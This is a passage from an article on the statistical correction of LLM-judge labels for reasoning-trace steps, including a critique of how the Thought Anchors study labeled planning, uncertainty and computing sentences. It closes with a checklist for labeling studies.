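Murugaboopathy and colleagues also used the human ratings to improve the judge, GPT-5-mini, which was too strict, especially towards the end of a trace. In the last fifth, it rated 59.9% of steps as sound, compared with 92.1% for people. The researchers told GPT-5-mini how far off its ratings were, overall and by step type and position, and had it re-rate 1,000 other steps. The gap between the shares of steps that GPT-5-mini and people rated as sound fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

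The judge became more lenient but no better at finding errors. It caught 18 of the 84 unsound steps before the feedback and 17 after it, while its false alarms fell from 144 to 76. On a test of web agents where the judge's overall rate was already nearly right, the same procedure increased the error in that rate from 0.4 to 38.6 points. The researchers therefore recommend giving feedback only if the initial bias is clear, and then checking the judge against new human labels. Anyone who changes the prompt this way still has to correct the final result, using errors measured with the new prompt.

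### Labels as explanatory variables

In the LUCID regressions, the soundness rating is the outcome, and the type of step is one of the explanatory variables. GPT-5-mini also assigned the types, and people never checked them. When another model, GLM-5.2, classified 200 of the steps, it agreed with GPT-5-mini on only 52% (kappa = 0.42). GLM-5.2 labeled as verification just four of the 33 steps that GPT-5-mini had given that label. DSL corrected the ratings but not the types, so the coefficients for verification depend on labels that may be mostly wrong.

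Farahat corrects labels on this side of the regression by adjusting two averages. One is the share of steps with the label. The other is the average of the outcome *Y* times the label:

$$\tilde m = \bar J + \overline{(H-J)}_{\text{audit}}, \qquad \tilde m_Y = \overline{YJ} + \overline{Y(H-J)}_{\text{audit}}$$

The corrected average outcome for the category is $\tilde m_Y/\tilde m$. To allow for other variables, the researcher divides the data into groups with similar characteristics, then corrects the averages within each group.

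In the earlier invented example, there are 200 planning steps and 800 computing steps, and each type changes the answer 10% of the time. The judge labels 50 unusually influential computing steps as planning, so the measured rates are 14% for planning and 8.7% for computing. If the audit sample reflects these errors exactly, the correction lowers the share of planning steps from 0.25 to 0.20 and the average of outcome times label from 0.035 to 0.020. The corrected rate for planning is 0.020 / 0.20 = 10%, and the corrected rate for computing is also 10%.

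The classic correction for mislabeled categories fails here because it assumes that the mislabeled steps are typical of their true category. It divides the observed difference of 5.3 points by 0.8, which is the judge's precision for planning minus its miss rate among the other steps (zero here). The result is a difference of 6.7 points when the true one is zero. Farahat's method instead measures the outcomes of the mislabeled steps directly, so it requires both the human label and the outcome for every audited step. In a resampling experiment like that of Bogdan and colleagues, the researcher would have to measure how much each audited step affects the answer.

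### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A single label per step discards information the judge could provide. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, how likely each category was for texts from three social science datasets. They compared regressions that used these probabilities with ones that used only the most likely category.

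Without human labels, the judge's probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in only five of nine combinations of dataset and model. After correction with human labels, they did so in all nine. The error fell by 3.4 to 20.8% with a correction like plain PPI, and by 0.6 to 4.1% with DSL. The gain is smaller with DSL because its prediction model already recovers some of the lost information. The probabilities don't have to be accurate to help. For example, if a judge gives planning a probability of 70% on one step and 95% on another, those values are useful as long as people agree with the planning label more often on the second step. Probabilities could be useful for reasoning traces because many steps fall near a boundary between categories, but they require a longer output and a new prompt to validate.

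The same results show that correction doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. For the dataset on protests, regressions on the uncorrected labels had lower error than the corrected regressions for all three models. The judges' bias was apparently small there, and correction added noise from a sample of only 450 human labels. But a researcher can't know in advance whether the bias will be small, and an interval computed from uncorrected labels doesn't account for it.

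### When the human labels contain errors

All these methods assume the audit labels are correct. In one LUCID test, randomly reversing 10% of the human ratings used for feedback increased the remaining gap from 1.9 to 6.6 points. To deal with such errors, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the DSL correction twice. Ordinary coders label the whole audit sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the judge's.

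Suppose two coders label 500 steps and agree on 400. An expert then reviews most of the 100 disagreements and a random 40 of the agreements. If the expert overturns two of those 40, about 20 of the 400 agreed labels are probably wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss these errors. The expert can review disagreements more often, but every step must have a known chance of being reviewed.

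In simulations and on a dataset of Wikipedia comments, the method's 95% intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time. Its error was 10 to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative. The method estimates what the expert would say about every step, so if the expert consistently confuses rechecking with backtracking, the corrected result will contain the same error.

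### What correction costs

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies for the many wrong conclusions that uncorrected model labels produced in their study. People labeled texts chosen at random, texts on which the model had low confidence, or texts selected by an algorithm that predicts the model's errors. The researchers then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or mixed them and applied a correction such as DSL. They tested each approach that used the model's labels with three ways of choosing the model, which brings the total to 21.

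With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave a rate of 30 to 40%. Corrections reduced the rate to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%.

Many of these missed effects are unavoidable with small samples. The benchmark was the full set of human labels, which often covered thousands of texts, and a few hundred labels are too few to detect all the same effects. In the "Verify" example, two models with 500 audited steps each would have a margin of about 3.6 points on the difference between them, so a true difference of 3 points would usually go undetected. The uncorrected labels would show a significant difference, but it could come entirely from the judge's errors. The rule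 of thumb from Chen and colleagues implies that fewer effects would be missed with judges that agree more closely with people than the 2025 models in this test.

### What no correction can repair

A correction replaces the judge's version of a category with the human coders' version. If the codebook doesn't specify whether rechecking a sum counts as backtracking, the corrected share of backtracking steps depends on how the coders happened to decide, even if the margin of error is narrow. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that models can't resolve an ambiguity in the concept they are supposed to label. The remedy is to rewrite the definition and label the steps again. The correction also can't detect that a span started in the wrong place if the judge divided the trace and people only labeled the resulting spans.

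A correction also can't repair a steering vector built from wrong labels. In the "Verify" example, about 35% of the steps that the judge flagged aren't checks, and correcting the reported share doesn't remove their activations from the average. The researcher has to relabel the steps, recalculate the vector, and then repeat the steering experiments, because the model wrote all the earlier text with the old vector applied. A probe trained on wrong labels also needs retraining, though the researcher can use the audit sample to measure how well the old probe predicts human labels.

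## Checking a published finding against its labels

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) is a good paper to practice on because it includes the full labeling prompt and a long labeled trace. Its main claim is that planning and uncertainty sentences affect a model's final answer more than computation sentences do.

The study's 20 traces come from ten math problems that a distilled R1 model solved 25 to 75% of the time. The importance of a sentence *S* is the distance between two sets of final answers: the answers *A* from 100 continuations that keep *S*, and the answers *A′* from those that replace it with a sentence *T* of a different meaning (about half of another 100, on average):

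$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A\mid S)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and gives disproportionate weight to large shifts. If answers can only be right or wrong, a sentence that raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60% scores 0.184, about 33 times as much as one that raises it from 30% to 35%.

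Measuring the influence of a single sentence doesn't require labels. In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposes converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. The chance of the right answer, 19, then rises sharply. That result would stand even if GPT-4o had mislabeled every sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Thought Branches*, arguing that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling. The labels matter only for the claim about which kinds of sentence are influential.

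### What the paper reports about its labels

The 2025 text of *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, describes no comparison between GPT-4o's labels and human ones. The README for their code names the labeling prompt and the file that stores the labels, but mentions no human labels. *ReasoningFlow*, by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, is inconsistent on this point. One of its tables lists the *Thought Anchors* labels as checked by several human annotators, but the accompanying text states that no earlier scheme had such a check. The table is probably wrong. Bogdan and colleagues have since revised their paper, so anyone relying on the labels should also search the newest version for a human comparison.

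The prompt gives GPT-4o the problem and the whole trace. GPT-4o must assign each sentence one or more labels and list the earlier sentences it depends on. The prompt says the results will be used to "build a dependency graph and perform causal analysis". It doesn't mention the hypothesis, so it doesn't obviously bias GPT-4o toward planning.

The dependency task is a bigger risk than the stated purpose. GPT-4o has to identify which sentences the later text builds on while it chooses the labels, so it may be more likely to label a sentence as a plan if much of the later text builds on it. Asking for the labels in a separate call that shows only the earlier text would remove this risk.

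The prompt also blurs the boundary between self-checking and uncertainty management. One of its examples describes sentence 24 as plugging in an answer to verify it, which fits the definition of self-checking, but the sample output labels that sentence as uncertainty management. In addition, GPT-4o could give a sentence several labels, while the analysis assigns each sentence to one category, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose between them.

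### One category, several behaviors

The labeled trace is for the hexadecimal problem. Of its 74 sentences, GPT-4o labeled 24 as computing, 15 as fact retrieval, 13 as uncertainty management, 12 as consolidating results, 8 as planning, 1 as self-checking, and 1 as problem setup. Another label would also be defensible for several of these sentences under the same prompt.

| Sentence | GPT-4o's label | Another defensible label |
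|---|---|---|
| "Hmm, let's see." | Uncertainty management | Unknown (the prompt's label for filler) |
| "Let me check that." | Uncertainty management | Self-checking |
| "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value…" (sentence 13) | Planning | Uncertainty management, which includes alternative plans |
| "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." | Planning | Uncertainty management |
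| "Wait, but 66666 in hex is 5 digits…" (it goes on to multiply 5 by 4) | Uncertainty management | Computing |
| "6×65536=393216", calculated a second time as a check | Computing | Self-checking |

Confusing planning with uncertainty management hardly affects the main claim, since both are on the same side of the comparison, but confusing either with computing would affect it.

The 13 sentences labeled uncertainty management include filler, announced checks, questions and noticed contradictions, but none abandons one approach for another. Sentence 13 comes closest to that in the trace, and GPT-4o labeled it as planning. The abstract describes thought anchors as "typically planning or backtracking sentences", but a high average for uncertainty management doesn't show that backtracking is responsible, because another behavior in the category could account for it.

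Other schemes separate these behaviors. The steering-vector prompt from Venhoff and colleagues, which *Thought Anchors* builds on, has separate labels for stated uncertainty and backtracking. *Base Models Know How to Reason*, also by Venhoff and colleagues, describes a category for expressing uncertainty that excludes new hypotheses and plans for later steps. Dividing the uncertainty sentences this way and recalculating the averages would show which behavior accounts for the effect.

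### What the probe adds

Right after introducing the labels, Bogdan and colleagues mention that probes can distinguish the categories with high accuracy. Their probe's macro-F1 of 0.71 can't validate the labels, because a probe can also learn the judge's mistakes.

The probe recovered 79% of the sentences that GPT-4o had labeled as uncertainty management. For planning, it recovered only about 60%, the lowest share of the eight categories, since the published errors add up to 40%. Planning may be harder to recover because the label covers different things, such as the guess about leading zeros in the table. For uncertainty management, the probe may have relied heavily on words like "Wait", since it used the model's last layer, close to where the model chooses its next word. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a classifier that sees only the words, which would help settle this.

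### Errors that would weaken or strengthen the finding

Random errors would leave the finding understated, but a tendency to label influential computing sentences as planning could produce the whole effect.

An invented example shows how few errors this would take. GPT-4o labeled 29.5% of sentences as planning or uncertainty management and 32.7% as computing, or 295 and 327 out of every 1,000. Suppose 30 of the 295 should have been labeled computing. The table compares two cases.

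| | Errors unrelated to influence | Errors on influential sentences |
|---|---|---|
| True average, planning and uncertainty | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| True average, computing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average influence of the 30 mislabeled sentences | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Measured average, planning and uncertainty | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Measured average, computing | 1.00 | 0.63 |

On the left, the errors shrink a real difference by a tenth. On the right, they make planning and uncertainty sentences appear more than twice as influential as computing ones when there is no difference. Kappa would be the same in both cases because both have the same 30 errors. An influence of five times the average is realistic for a few sentences because the measure weights large shifts so heavily.

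There is some evidence against the case on the right, in which GPT-4o labels any important-looking sentence as planning. If it did, planning sentences would probably have done better on the cruder forced-answer measure too, but computing sentences ranked highest. The boundary between planning and computing is also fairly clear in the labeled trace, where most computing sentences are plain arithmetic.

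Errors between uncertainty management and self-checking are harder to assess. Self-checking sentences have relatively low importance on average, so typical checks mislabeled as uncertainty management would lower that category's average and understate the finding. But some of these checks are influential. In a problem about page numbers, GPT-4o gave the uncertainty management label to a sentence that introduces another check of the hundreds place. Including that sentence raised the probability of the later final-answer sentence by 0.41. Relabeling it as self-checking might lower the average for uncertainty management rather than raise it.

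An error unrelated to the labels probably makes computing sentences look more important than they are, which works against the finding. These sentences produce fewer replacements with a different meaning, so their scores are based on fewer continuations, and small samples differ more by chance, which raises the divergence. With two possible answers and no real effect, comparing 10 continuations with 100 gives an average score of about 0.055, while comparing 50 with 100 gives about 0.015.

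### Replications

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and found the same ranking. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of the first model, but the second experiment used the same ten problems and the same categories, so errors in the labels could recur.

They also measured a sentence's importance by attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the network, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about planning, uncertainty or self-checking. These categories again come from GPT-4o's labels. A sentence's attention score had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences.

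*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention measure on a 7-billion-parameter model, with Gemini 3 as the judge. Many of the influential sentences were again planning or self-reflection. Using a different judge makes this a more useful test of the labels, but the paper describes Gemini 3 labeling only the influential sentences. Finding that half of them are planning would be notable if planning made up 15% of the whole trace, but not if it made up 50%.

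The clearest contrary result comes from a five-day course project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*. They resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning about 18 invented criminal cases in which its verdict varied, and had GPT-4o label the sentences in February 2026. They found that the influential sentences mostly recalled facts, and suspect that legal reasoning depends more on weighing many facts and less on planning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which estimates importance by another method, also found that the structure of reasoning differs notably between domains.

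But the categories could produce the same contrast. They come from math, where recalling a formula and arguing for a conclusion are usually separate steps. In a legal case, a sentence recalling that the defendant used a scale for dieting is also a rebuttal, but the closest label is fact retrieval. The legal traces also contained a lot of fact retrieval, so most of the influential sentences could have that label even if the average fact-retrieval sentence had little influence. *Thought Anchors* compares averages, so the two results may not conflict.

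Another follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, disabled 20 receiver heads and recalculated sentence importance on one problem with 12 continuations. The planning sentences whose importance rose most contained phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and the author suspected that the judge had mislabeled them. This is weak evidence about importance, but the suspected mislabeling matches the overlap in the labeled trace.

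Bogdan and Macar call their work in *Thought Anchors* preliminary and list differences between problem domains as an open question. The evidence so far makes it likely that, on hard math problems, sentences that direct the reasoning matter more than sentences that carry out computations. It doesn't establish that backtracking has a special role or that the ranking holds outside math.

### The cheapest decisive check

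Bogdan and Macar published the code and the continuations, so nobody has to repeat the expensive resampling. A new judge could relabel all roughly 2,900 sentences for about $14, at the price Young paid per trace for Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. Relabeling is a good first step, but the new judge may share GPT-4o's mistakes.

The quickest check that could settle the question for these traces is to have two people label 300 sentences: the five most influential in each of the 20 traces, and ten drawn at random from the rest of each trace. They need clear rules for the disputed boundaries and should see only the problem and the trace up to the sentence they are labeling, not its importance score or GPT-4o's label. At a minute per sentence, this would take each person five hours.

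The main result is the share of planning and uncertainty sentences among the 100 most influential sentences. If those categories make up 29.5% of the trace and have no special influence, their share should usually fall between about 21% and 38%, though the range should be somewhat wider because the sentences come from only ten problems. A share of 60% would support the finding. If the share is near 30% and many of GPT-4o's planning labels were changed to computing, most of the finding came from GPT-4o's labeling. The random sentences show how common each category is under the human labels, and weighting all 300 sentences by their chance of selection gives corrected averages.

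### What a labeling study should report

*Thought Anchors* already provides much of what a reader needs: the prompt, the judge and the months of labeling (April and May 2025), the share of each category, and the data. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues are a good model for the human side, because they report who labeled the traces, how well the labelers agreed before discussion, and how several judges did on the same traces. A study that builds claims on labels should report:

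- the full codebook and prompt, including how much of the trace the judge sees and how several labels become one
- how the traces were divided into steps
- the judge's dated version, provider, settings and dates of use
- who the human labelers were, what they could see, and their agreement before discussion
- how the human-labeled sample was drawn, with the number of traces and problems
- a table of the judge's labels against the human ones, separately for each model or condition compared
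- the finding itself under other judges and prompts, and after correction with the human labels
- a file with every step, its labels and whatever the study measured about it

A high kappa is not equally useful for every claim, so the evidence has to match what the study does with the labels.

| Claim | Main danger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A behavior makes up a certain share of the steps | False flags and misses don't cancel | A random human-labeled sample that includes unflagged steps, and a corrected share with its interval |
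| One model shows a behavior more than another | The judge's errors differ between the models | A separate human-labeled sample for each model, unless the gap is too large for plausible errors to explain |
| One category is more influential than another | Errors depend on influence | Blind human labels for the most influential steps and a random sample of the others |
| A behavior corresponds to a direction in the activations | False flags come from one similar category, or spans start in the wrong place | Precision of at least 0.8 to 0.9, the sources of the false flags, agreement on boundaries, and a different scorer for the steering results |
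| The model is really planning or checking internally | The label describes only the text | An experiment that changes the trace or the activations, such as planting an error that a real check would catch |
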